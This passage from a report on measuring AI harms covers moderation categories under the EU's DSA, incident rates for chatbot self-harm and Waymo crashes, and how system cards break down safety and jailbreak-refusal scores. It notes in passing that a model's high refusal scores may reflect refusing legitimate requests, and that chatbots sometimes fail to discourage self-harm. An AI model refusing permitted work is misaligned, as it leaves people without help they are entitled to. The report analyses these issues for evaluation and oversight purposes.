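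The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) shows how a badly defined catch-all can compete with the specific categories. The Act requires online platforms to report every content moderation decision, such as removing a post, to a public database, which the EU set up in September 2023 (*The DSA Transparency Database*, 2023). Platforms must choose one of 17 categories for each decision. In *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026), Ranucci, Leijten and Graus count 14 categories that name a kind of harmful or illegal content and three catch-alls.

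One catch-all category covers other violations of the platform's own terms. Its subcategories include nudity, age restrictions and prohibited goods, which overlap with the main categories for cyber violence, the protection of minors and unsafe products. Content that breaks a specific rule in a platform's terms also violates the terms, so both the specific label and the catch-all are accurate. Ranucci and colleagues suggest that a platform worried about enforcement may find the vaguer label safer.

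It isn't clear how many decisions platforms have put in the catch-all category. Ranucci and colleagues cite an estimate from *Automated Transparency* (2024) that more than 99.8 per cent of reports are based on the platform's terms rather than a law. They sometimes describe this as the catch-all's share, but the database records the grounds for a decision separately from its category. A platform can cite its own terms and still choose "scams", so this figure doesn't show how often platforms used the catch-all.

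Their own study examined the rules platforms set rather than the decisions they made. They used a language model, GPT-4.1, to match 447 policy documents from 31 services to the 17 categories. The catch-all received 1,330 of the 6,225 matches (21.4 per cent), more than any other category. In 352 cases, the model also matched the same passage to scams. This is weak evidence, because the one person who checked a sample agreed with only 12 per cent of the model's catch-all labels. The overlap in the official definitions is more convincing, since anyone can confirm it by reading them.

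A better catch-all category would include only cases that fit nowhere else and would require a short description of each. Ranucci and colleagues recommend clearer boundaries between subcategories and more required fields, including one for the kind of rule a platform enforced. Many platform rules, such as those on who may open an account, aren't about harm, so they don't fit a list of harms.

### When the categories change

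Moving cases out of a catch-all category can create a false trend. Suppose a database has 300 incidents under "other" one year, including 60 cases of psychological harm, and psychological harm gets its own category the next year. If the number of incidents of each kind stays the same, "other" falls by 20 per cent and the new category starts at 60. Readers could mistake the fall for progress and the 60 cases for a new danger.

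Relabelling the old incidents, as the MIT tracker's team plans to do, solves this if the records contain enough detail. If they don't, the database's editors can label one year's incidents under both systems and publish both sets of counts, so readers can see how much of the change came from the new categories. This adjustment may not be right for earlier years, when "other" might have contained a different mix of incidents.

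Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a taxonomy can cover every incident without overlaps and still be detailed enough to be useful. Having several levels helps. Khan and Prithula, for example, intend their 11 broad categories to stay fixed while researchers add new types of harm beneath them. Counts for the broad categories would then stay comparable over time, unless a new type drew in incidents that coders had previously put elsewhere.

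### Privacy and attackers

Small counts can identify people. If a report lists one suicide attempt by a teenage user in a small town, neighbours may know who it was. Leaving out that number isn't enough if the report gives the total and all the others, because readers can find it by subtraction. Sidhu and colleagues note that logging users' data raises privacy concerns even when companies remove names or combine records.

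Categories can also matter more when personal details are removed. The DSA database leaves out the moderated posts for privacy reasons, so the category is often the main clue to what a platform removed. A company could publish broad categories and let regulators or approved researchers examine the finer ones under confidentiality rules.

Detailed test results could also help attackers. If a chatbot refuses 99.9 per cent of dangerous requests in 11 categories but only 91 per cent in the twelfth, attackers can use a published table to choose their target. The advantage may be small for a public chatbot, which attackers can test for themselves, but greater for systems that few people can access. Developers can limit the risk by keeping successful attack prompts secret and delaying publication of a serious weakness until they have fixed it. Withholding such results permanently would be harder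 to justify, because customers most need to know about the weakest categories.

### When to split

Two kinds of harm belong in separate categories if they differ in severity, cause, the safeguard that prevents them or the group of people they affect. A fatal overdose and a day's nausea differ in severity. Abuse images in training data and abuse images that users generate with AI differ in cause. Self-harm and bad financial advice need different safeguards. Harms to children need their own figures if most of a chatbot's users are adults. If two harms match on all four, as with the same billing error in two currencies, separating them makes each figure less certain and gives the reader nothing more to act on.

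Applying all four distinctions at once soon produces too many categories. Twelve harms, three levels of severity and four age groups make 144 combinations, so a budget of 1,200 tests allows only about eight for each. Separate tables for harm, severity and age group would leave more tests in each category. A report could then give combined figures only where they matter most, such as for severe harm to children.

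The categories also don't need equal numbers of tests. A developer with 1,200 tests could use 650 for the most severe harm and 50 for each of the other 11. If no test produced a harmful result, the upper bound on the rate would be about 0.5 per cent for the most severe harm and 6 per cent for each of the others. People who run incident databases can't choose how many cases they receive, but they can record the finer category for every case and publish a rate for a category only once it has enough cases. Until then, they can publish the count, so that a rare and severe harm isn't hidden within a larger category.

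## Can incident records show that a harm is becoming rarer?

Incident records can show that a harm is becoming rarer only if someone also knows how much people used the AI systems and what share of the harms the records include. For most harms, outsiders know neither. Driverless cars come closest to meeting these conditions, because at least one company publishes the miles its cars drive. For chatbots and self-harm, researchers have made a rough estimate, largely from figures that OpenAI published about ChatGPT.

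### Three reasons for a rising count

The number of incidents in a database depends on three quantities:

Recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × share of harms recorded

Suppose people use a chatbot a million times in one year, one use in 10,000 causes harm, and a database records a tenth of the cases. The database gains ten incidents that year. The next year, use triples, only one use in 20,000 causes harm, and the database records a fifth of the cases. It gains 30 incidents that year, although each use is half as likely to cause harm.

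Santoro (2026) points out in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that if reported harms double, systems may be failing more often, detection or reporting may have improved, or use may have doubled. Each explanation would call for a different policy.

Dividing incident counts by exposure helps only if both figures cover the same systems. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divided driverless car incidents from the AI Incident Database by miles driven in California. The monthly count rose very slightly while the rate per mile fell, which the paper interprets as a sign that growing use explains the counts. But neither trend was statistically significant (p = 0.775 and p = 0.274), and the paper acknowledges that the incidents came from several jurisdictions, not just California.

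### Asking a question that has a denominator

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method that requires analysts to choose a denominator before counting. Every question has the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" S is the subject, the people or things at risk. O is the opportunity that exposes them to harm, R is the risk event to count, and T is the timeframe. For driverless cars, S could be the cars, O a million miles on public roads, R a crash that causes injury or damage, and T a year.

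The analyst then estimates the total harm (H) and the exposure (E) in two periods. The method has four tiers of evidence:

1. Direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as official crash reports.
2. An estimate that combines several partial sources.
3. A plausible range from experts.
4. No estimate, if the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

The conclusion gets the confidence level of its weakest estimate. If H has grown more slowly than E, harm per exposure has fallen. Together with the trend in exposure, this gives four possible trajectories:

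| | Harm per exposure falling | Harm per exposure rising |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Mitigating: monitor closely | Escalating: urgent attention |
| Exposure falling | Receding: continue the strategy | Concentrating: targeted measures |

If either trend is flat or too uncertain, the harm is labeled Unclassifiable. The labels describe only the direction of the trends, so a Mitigating harm can still be large, and its total can still grow if exposure rises faster than harm per exposure falls.

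Comparing harm between two periods is easier than estimating the amount in either, because a database can miss most cases as long as it records the same share each time. If it records a tenth of cases in both years, recorded cases rise or fall in the same proportion as actual cases. The comparison can mislead if the recorded share changes, as it may after a much-publicised lawsuit or a new reporting rule.

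### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on conversations in which US users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a chatbot encouraging those thoughts or failing to discourage them. They found no direct count, so they combined partial sources in three steps.

They estimated that weekly US users of all chatbots rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025, using ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of web traffic to AI chatbots and the share of its users who live in the US. They then assumed that 0.15 per cent of these users had a relevant conversation each week, a figure OpenAI had published for ChatGPT. They used OpenAI's test results to estimate that the chatbot responded badly about 60 per cent of the time until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October.

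| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with an undesired response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harm per exposure | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

Harm per exposure fell to about 0.55 of its earlier level while exposure rose, so the trajectory is "Mitigating". (The paper prints the harm-per-exposure ratio upside down, as 3/1.7, but its result is right.)

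The researchers assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They then simulated many combinations of values within those ranges. This gave weights of 58.6 per cent for Mitigating, 31.6 per cent for Unclassifiable and 9.8 per cent for Escalating. The weight for Unclassifiable is large mainly because the program adds to it when the simulated trends differ in direction. Without that adjustment, the same inputs would give Mitigating about 82 per cent and Escalating about 14 per cent. The researchers chose the uncertainty factors by judgement, so none of these weights is a measured probability.

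The simulation also makes the evidence look more varied than it is. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by OpenAI's failure rates, so dividing harm by exposure gives an average of those rates. The 45 per cent fall is the improvement OpenAI reported, averaged over the months of each year, and is not based on any incident records.

Those failure rates came from test conversations that OpenAI chose for their difficulty. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) warns that error rates on such tests do not represent ordinary use. The true number of undesired responses in 2025 could be far below 4 million.

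Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that they extended ChatGPT's figures to every other chatbot and to users of all ages. ChatGPT's share of use fell from around 80 to 60 per cent over the period, so a growing share of use is covered only by this extrapolation. Google had published no comparable figure for Gemini, the second most popular chatbot, by May 2026. Most of the widely reported suicides involved teenagers, who are also drawn to companion apps such as Character AI. These apps tend to agree with their users, so their failure rates could be quite different from ChatGPT's.

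The annual totals also don't show that the weekly number of affected users rose and then fell. Under the paper's assumptions, about 31,000 US users a week had an undesired conversation in January 2024, and about 29,000 did in December 2025, although seven times as many people were using chatbots by then. The 2025 total was still higher than the 2024 total because use grew for seven months before the failure rate dropped. The researchers note that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a single period.

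### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI published its figures on 27 October 2025, after updating GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. It reported three harm categories separately:

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired responses in actual use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
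| Fall in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Passed automated tests, previous GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Passed automated tests, updated GPT-5 | 92% | 91% | 97% |

Platformer, a technology newsletter, applied the percentages to ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users. The results were about 560,000 people showing signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million showing suicidal intent and 1.2 million who may be too attached to the chatbot. The groups overlap, so the three numbers can't be added to get a total. They are estimates of how many people talked to ChatGPT in a vulnerable state, regardless of how it replied or what happened to them afterwards, so they measure exposure rather than harm.

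Separate categories make the improvement easier to judge. Failures in the automated tests fell by 89 per cent for psychosis or mania and 94 per cent for emotional reliance, but by only 61 per cent for suicide and self-harm, which is probably the most dangerous of the three.

The figures for actual use are harder to interpret because OpenAI gave only relative changes. A 65 per cent reduction could be a fall from 10 per cent to 3.5 per cent, or from 1 per cent to 0.35 per cent. heise online's *ChatGPT*, a news report, wrongly inferred from the claimed reduction of 65 to 80 per cent that more than 20 per cent of responses still fell short. OpenAI also didn't separate failures by severity. A response that does "not fully comply" might omit a helpline number or encourage someone to hurt themselves.

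These conversations are also hard to detect. As with Amazon's scans, false alarms can outnumber true cases, and OpenAI notes that a small change in measurement can noticeably alter the result. The company expects to keep revising its definitions and warns that later figures may not be comparable with these.

Reviews by clinicians support the claim that the new model did better on difficult conversations, but they don't test OpenAI's estimates for actual use. More than 170 clinicians from a network that OpenAI had built helped with the work, and psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 responses. The reviewers agreed with one another on whether a response was acceptable 71 to 77 per cent of the time, although some of that agreement would be expected by chance.

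### Driverless cars, where someone counts the miles

US companies must report certain driverless car crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 relevant reports in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that the cars' mileage rose from about 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 reports per million miles. Their program gave Mitigating a weight of 91 per cent.

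That is probably too confident, because the calculation doesn't account for NHTSA's change to its reporting rule in June 2025. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, explain that companies previously had to report any physical contact, while the new rule sets minimum levels of damage. They judged 78 per cent of the crashes they studied from before 2025 to be too minor for an ordinary driver to report to the police. Part of the fall in 2025 could therefore be due to companies no longer reporting minor contact.

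Mileage data is also incomplete, although Santoro calls driverless cars the one area of AI where the denominator problem largely doesn't exist. No federal rule requires companies to report mileage, and Teoh and colleagues could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, which publishes its miles voluntarily. They identified 41 fairly serious crashes involving driverless cars from Cruise, a rival that has since closed its service, but couldn't calculate a rate without Cruise's mileage.

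*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), the main peer-reviewed study, is Waymo's own. It covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver and divides crashes into 11 types. Its data on human drivers are police-reported crashes and miles travelled. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers. Human Progress, a website that collects reports of improving trends, lists the reductions in injury crashes by type: 96 per cent at intersections, 93 per cent for single-vehicle crashes, 92 per cent for pedestrians, 82 per cent for both cyclists and motorcyclists, and 74 per cent for side impacts.

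Teoh and colleagues provide an outside check in a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. Two of the three work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund. The team read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024, which they compared with human drivers' crashes in the same areas, excluding motorways.

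| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Waymo rate ÷ human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |
| Hitting a car from behind | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.37) |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03) |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 (0.26 to 0.59) |
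| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 (0.03 to 1.69) |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |
| No injury | 43 | 0.86 | 2.35 | 0.37 (0.27 to 0.49) |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32) |
| Fatal | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |

The remaining seven crashes were non-fatal but of unknown severity. Even if all seven caused injuries, Waymo's injury rate would be about 72 per cent below the human rate.

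The overall reduction of 68 per cent doesn't apply to every type of crash. For cyclists, the interval runs from a large reduction to more than three times the human rate, so 50 million miles were not enough to show whether Waymo's rate was lower. More driving has made the comparison clearer. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles and reported nine crashes that injured cyclists, while human drivers would have had about 65 over the same distance.

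### Whether Waymo's own rate is falling

Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers can show whether the cars are safer, but readers need Waymo's own crash rate at different times to see whether they are getting safer. In the data from Teoh and colleagues, Waymo's crashes rose from 16 in 2023 to 47 in 2024, while the rate fell from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles. The rate fell in both Phoenix and San Francisco, so a shift towards the safer city can't explain the change. But the fall could be due to chance, because there were only 16 crashes in 2023.

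Waymo's newer figures are cumulative, which makes recent changes hard to see. It reported 0.71 injury crashes per million miles up to December 2025, and 0.67 up to June 2026. Subtracting the earlier totals from the later ones gives a rate of about 0.6 for the 100.6 million miles added. Those miles include Atlanta for the first time.

The same subtraction shows an increase in injuries from secondary crashes, which follow from an earlier collision and which Waymo lists as a separate type. Secondary crashes caused injuries 11 times in the first 170.7 million miles and 12 times in the next 100.6 million, so the rate nearly doubled, provided Waymo didn't reclassify any older crashes. The numbers are small enough that this could also be chance, but a reader who saw only the overall injury rate wouldn't know to watch for it.

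### Objections to the comparison

The human benchmark depends heavily on how researchers calculate it. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues estimate about 1.5. Waymo raises the human figure to account for injury crashes not reported to the police, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues make neither adjustment, but they also leave out Waymo's minor crashes, including some with slight injuries. The two methods give almost the same reduction in injury crashes, 82 and 81 per cent, which makes it less likely that either result is due to the method used.

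The findings agree less well about individual cities. Teoh and colleagues found 35 per cent fewer crashes of all severities in San Francisco and 76 per cent fewer in Phoenix. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the robotaxis had a slightly higher crash rate than human drivers in Austin, based on only two crashes. Someone deciding whether to allow robotaxis in a new city therefore can't assume the average will apply there. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) raise another limitation, that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

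Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a US campaign group, objects that many of Waymo's cars are empty when they crash. In a letter quoted by The Verge Today, the group puts the share at 45 per cent and argues that an empty car will have a lower injury rate however well it drives. Teoh and colleagues found a similar share, 31 of 64, and agree that this lowers the injury rate. Of the 33 crashes in which the car was occupied, 15 involved an injury or were of unknown severity. If the same proportion applied to all 64, Waymo's rate for such crashes would still be about two-thirds below the rate for human drivers. This rough correction suggests that empty cars account for only part of the difference.

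Whether to make the correction depends on the question. A city benefits when fewer people are in crashes, unless empty robotaxis add so much traffic that they cause other crashes. The rate in occupied cars matters more to a passenger.

The campaign group also says that about 80 per cent of Waymo's crashes are rear-end impacts, compared with about 30 per cent for human drivers. These figures are shares of all crashes, so they don't show how often rear-end crashes happen. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares the mix of crashes in driverless and human-driven cars, explains that a type of crash becomes a smaller share of the total if its rate falls by more than the overall crash rate. Rear-end crashes can therefore become a larger share because other crashes have fallen faster. The share also depends on which crashes the analyst includes. Among crashes serious enough to report to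 the police, Teoh and colleagues found that rear-end collisions made up 30 per cent for Waymo and 31 per cent for humans.

Others think the average human driver is the wrong standard. Streetsblog NYC (2026), a publication that campaigns for safer streets, calls being safer than humans "better than nothing" but considers it too low a standard. Human crash rates include crashes by drunk, distracted or aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues accept that beating this average doesn't make a car "safe". They consider it equally legitimate to compare the car with how well a person could drive, but say this needs more detailed data.

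### Why deaths remain hard to judge

No Waymo car in the IIHS study was in a fatal crash. Human drivers have about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, so they would have only about one in 50 million miles. If Waymo's cars had the same rate, there would be a one-in-three chance of no fatal crashes over that distance. By the rule of three, the data rule out only rates above 0.06 per million miles, nearly three times the human rate.

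Waymo would need about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to bring that upper bound down to the human rate. It has now driven twice that distance, but its summary table combines deaths and serious injuries as "serious injury or worse", so the table doesn't show how many of these crashes were fatal. Waymo does publish the federal report numbers, which researchers can use to look up individual crashes.

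The published percentages imply three crashes in the merged category up to December 2025 and still three by June 2026, about 100 million miles later. Waymo counts a crash in this category only if a police report confirms the severity. The later version of its page adds that cases without a police report by publication have the status "unknown". There may have been no further serious crashes, or some may still lack a police report. Three more confirmed cases would double the rate.

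### Harms with no denominator

It is hard to tell whether harm from deepfake scams, which use realistic AI-made videos, images or voices, is becoming rarer without a count of how many people encounter them. Mengesha and colleagues asked how many US residents who encounter deepfake investment scams lose money each year. Complaints of investment fraud of all kinds to the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, and losses rose from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, but the FBI's report had no AI section before that year, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

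Surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that only about 4.8 per cent of victims of mass-market fraud report it to a government body or a consumer organisation. If that share rose to 7.2 per cent, the number of reports would increase by half even if the amount of fraud stayed the same.

The denominator is even less certain. The researchers wanted the number of scam attempts that people encountered, which nobody records. They could have used the number of US adults on the internet, which was stable at about 249 million, and complaints per person would have risen by half. But if the number of attempts tripled over the same period, complaints per attempt would have fallen by half. The researchers suspected that attempts had grown faster than losses, but they labelled the trend Unclassifiable.

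Deliberate harms are especially hard to measure because attackers don't declare their attempts and failed attacks often go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues had the same difficulty measuring AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms. Recorded data breaches at those firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Firm size was missing from 892 of the 1,300 records, so the apparent fall among large firms could easily be due to this missing data.

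For some other harms, companies could count the exposure but don't have to. Santoro cites an estimate that 99 per cent of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants. The estimate doesn't show how many applicants' chances the software affected, and employers have no duty to disclose that number.

In healthcare, it is difficult to choose a denominator for the rate of harm. Santoro describes three options: every output of an AI system, every clinical decision that a system informed, and every patient visit in which one was running. A single hospital stay can produce hundreds of outputs, most of which no doctor sees, so a hospital that counted injuries per output could report a rate hundreds of times lower than if it counted them per visit. Santoro thinks clinical decisions could be counted if electronic patient records marked the ones that AI had informed, but most records don't.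 Even then, finding out whether the AI caused an injury would require a comparison with patients treated without it.

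## How do evaluation reports break results down by type of harm?

Unlike incident records, safety tests have a known denominator, the number of questions asked. Developers publish many of their results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models, often with a separate score for each type of harm. Readers can see from these scores which harms a model handles worst, but it is much harder to tell whether a model has improved, because developers change the tests between cards and often leave out the number of questions.

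### The categories in OpenAI's cards

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) covers three models: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI built its main safety test from difficult, realistic conversations, focusing on cases its existing models handled badly. The score is the share of responses that don't break OpenAI's content policies. The table compares Sol with the previous model, GPT-5.5, which also has scores in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026).

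| Category in July | GPT-5.5, April card | GPT-5.5, July card | GPT-5.6 Sol, July card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 97.9% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 99.3% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Extremism | 92.5% | 92.5% | 96.2% |
| Hate (hate and harassment in April) | 86.8% and 82.2% | 100% | 98.2% |
| Self-harm | 95.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% |
| Gore ("violence" in April) | 84.6% | 80.0% | 70.8% |
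| Sexual content | 92.5% | 94.4% | 94.8% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 94.1% | 93.8% | 97.3% |

These categories classify responses by their content, not by their effects on people. The table has no row for financial loss or privacy, both of which the MIT AI Incident Tracker counts separately. "Nonviolent illicit behaviour" presumably includes fraud, but a reader can't separate fraud from the other offences in that row. Factual errors, health advice, bias and damage to users' files have their own sections in the card, each with its own measure.

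Readers of the April card could easily have taken its "violence" score as a measure of whether the model would help plan an attack. The new name, "gore", prevents that misunderstanding. The policy behind the row prohibits gratuitously graphic content, while requests for help with violence fall under violent illicit behaviour.

The merged row for hate and harassment is more confusing. In April, GPT-5.5 scored 86.8 per cent on hate and 82.2 per cent on harassment, so a combined score should fall between the two. In July, the combined score was 100 per cent. OpenAI had found that the low hate score came from requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow. If OpenAI then removed or regraded those requests, the hate score would have risen without any change in the model, but that wouldn't explain the rise for harassment.

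In the July table, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 have the same scores in the merged row as in April's hate row, although all three had done worse on harassment. All 24 of their July scores match April's to the third decimal place, while seven of GPT-5.5's eight scores changed. OpenAI notes that results vary somewhat between runs, so it probably copied the older models' scores and retested only GPT-5.5. If so, the July table compares GPT-5.5 fairly with GPT-5.6, but may not compare either fairly with earlier models.

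### Scores without test counts

Neither table gives the number of conversations in each category or a confidence interval. For the smaller categories, a reader can work out the number from the scores. Every gore score in the two cards matches a whole number out of 65. Sol's 70.8 per cent is 46 out of 65, and Luna's 58.5 per cent is 38 out of 65. The test therefore very likely had 65 conversations or a multiple of 65. By the same reasoning, the extremism test probably had 53.

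If those numbers are right, Sol's lead over GPT-5.5 on extremism comes from just two conversations. GPT-5.4's perfect score in that category is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5.5 per cent, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. On gore, Sol failed six more conversations than GPT-5.5, which could easily be chance. Luna failed 14 more, which is much harder to explain by chance.

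OpenAI evidently tests at least some of these results for statistical significance. In April it wrote that regressions were not significant "for most categories", but it didn't name the exceptions.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has a more informative table for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. It gives the percentage of attacks that each model refused, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets. The interval widths suggest roughly 400 prompts per row. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are newer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

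| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8 (3.6 to 8.1) | 97.3 (95.6 to 98.7) | 85.8 (81.8 to 88.9) | 73.8 (69.1 to 77.9) |
| Biology, severe | 10.3 (7.4 to 13.5) | 98.2 (96.8 to 99.5) | 81.3 (77.0 to 84.9) | 73.0 (68.3 to 77.2) |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6 (17.6 to 25.7) | 94.7 (92.5 to 96.8) | 89.5 (86.0 to 92.2) | 77.0 (72.5 to 81.0) |
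| Violence, severe | 48.3 (43.2 to 53.3) | 98.3 (96.9 to 99.5) | 90.5 (87.1 to 93.1) | 89.3 (85.7 to 92.0) |
| Cyber | 59.0 (53.9 to 64.1) | 91.5 (88.4 to 94.4) | 79.8 (75.4 to 83.5) | 87.5 (83.8 to 90.5) |

Averaged over the five rows, GPT-6 Sol refused about 85 per cent of attacks and GPT-6 Luna about 80 per cent, but Luna did clearly better on cyber attacks. OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

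The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer models also needs careful interpretation, because OpenAI used attacks developed against earlier GPT models, which were bound to do badly. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking model not used in training, to check that Astra hadn't simply learned to recognise its training attacks.

Both the jailbreak table and the main safety tables report results for models without the filters and monitoring that OpenAI adds in its products. They show the risk that remains after the model's own training, not the residual risk to a ChatGPT user.

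### Following self-harm from card to card

Self-harm has had its own row in OpenAI's recent cards, so it should be one of the easier categories to follow. These are the failure rates on the difficult conversations:

| | April card | July card |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | 5.5% |

In the July card, the failure rate is a third lower for GPT-5.6 Sol (5.5 per cent) than for GPT-5.5 (8.3 per cent). Comparing each model's score at its own launch instead shows a rise of a third, from 4.1 to 5.5 per cent. The July comparison is better because OpenAI evaluated both models for the same card. Even so, if each model had faced 500 conversations, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the July one about one time in 12.

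GPT-5.5's failure rate doubled between the two cards, and it isn't clear why. OpenAI says that it tests the latest version of each older model, and that its policies, graders and datasets change over time. If an update made GPT-5.5 worse, GPT-5.4's rate of 1.3 per cent is still a fair baseline, and Sol fails about four times as often. If the grading became stricter, GPT-5.4's rate is out of date, and the real difference between it and Sol could be much smaller.

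There is more evidence for the decline from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. In the April card, OpenAI also tested how the models handled self-harm with images and in long conversations where software played a distressed user. Failures rose from 0.1 to 1.3 per cent with images and from 2.3 to 6.3 per cent in the simulated conversations. OpenAI still described GPT-5.5's results on the main test as "on par" with GPT-5.4's.

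In September, OpenAI changed the measure to a "safe completion rate", which covers a model's actions as well as its words. It reported that Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on every safety evaluation, and it warned against comparing the new scores with scores in earlier cards. So the published record for self-harm shows a decline, then probably an improvement, then a result that was at least no worse. A reader would need GPT-5.4's score on the September version of the test to find out whether Astra is as safe as GPT-5.4 was.

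Comparing each model only with the one before it can hide a gradual decline. If every new model were slightly worse than the last, each drop could be too small to be statistically significant while the total became large. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), for example, names GPT-5.2 as the main baseline. OpenAI could detect a gradual decline by retesting the same older model for every card. New cards now come out often enough for small declines to add up quickly. By late November 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed a card for GPT-6 Cyber, an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra and October updates for GPT-6 Sol and Luna.

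New categories also need a baseline. In August, OpenAI published its first separate evaluations for users under 18, in an update on GPT-5.6. This allowed the September card to compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in six categories: self-harm, eating disorders, emotional reliance, sexual content, gore, and age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. Astra scored higher in all six, with the largest gains in eating disorders and in age-restricted goods and challenges. Before August, a reader could not have told whether a safer model was safer for everyone or only for adults.

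### Estimating harm in ordinary use

OpenAI estimates how often ordinary users receive a harmful answer by taking real ChatGPT conversations from users who allow it, replacing the final reply with one from the new model, and labeling the results automatically. It does the same with the old model, so that errors in the method affect both.

Most of the 85 per cent fall in OpenAI's estimated harassment rate between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol must come from a change in method. In April, OpenAI estimated that 0.056 per cent of GPT-5.5's replies (56 per 100,000) violated its harassment policy. Less than three months later, it estimated about 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had changed its method substantially in between, and the direct comparison of the two models found no significant change in harassment.

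The direct comparison found two significant changes. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent of replies, and disallowed responses about mental health fell from 0.03 to 0.02 per cent. OpenAI concluded that the two models would produce about the same amount of disallowed content overall, but this combines categories that changed in opposite directions.

OpenAI used a significance level of 10 per cent and did not correct for testing several categories, which makes false alarms more likely. These choices are reasonable when a company is looking for problems before a release, because missing a problem may be worse than investigating a false alarm, but they are less suitable for showing that a harm has fallen.

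The simulation can't fully reproduce what would happen after release, because users wrote their messages in reply to the old model and might have written something different to the new one. OpenAI also left out conversations with images. When it simulated GPT-5.5 and compared the results with that model's real use, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.2, and errors were larger for rarer harms.

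### Anthropic's changing categories

Anthropic, which develops Claude, also reorganises its tests. *Section 8*, a third-party summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists three changes from earlier cards. Anthropic added a category for illegal and controlled substances, split suicide and self-harm from disordered eating, and merged separate tests for the grooming and sexualisation of children into one.

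The split fits the criteria for dividing harms discussed earlier, because someone in immediate danger needs a different response from someone asking for an extreme diet. But it also prevents comparison with the older model's results, unless Anthropic publishes those separately for each topic.

By contrast, Anthropic merged its two child safety tests into one score. It could calculate that score for older models from their separate results, but readers can't work out the two separate scores from the combined one.

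Mythos Preview gave harmless responses to 97.84 per cent of requests that broke the rules, about 1.4 percentage points less than the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The rate of harmful responses therefore nearly tripled, from about 0.8 to 2.2 per cent. Part of that rise could be because the new category changed the mix of requests.

### One grade for twelve hazards

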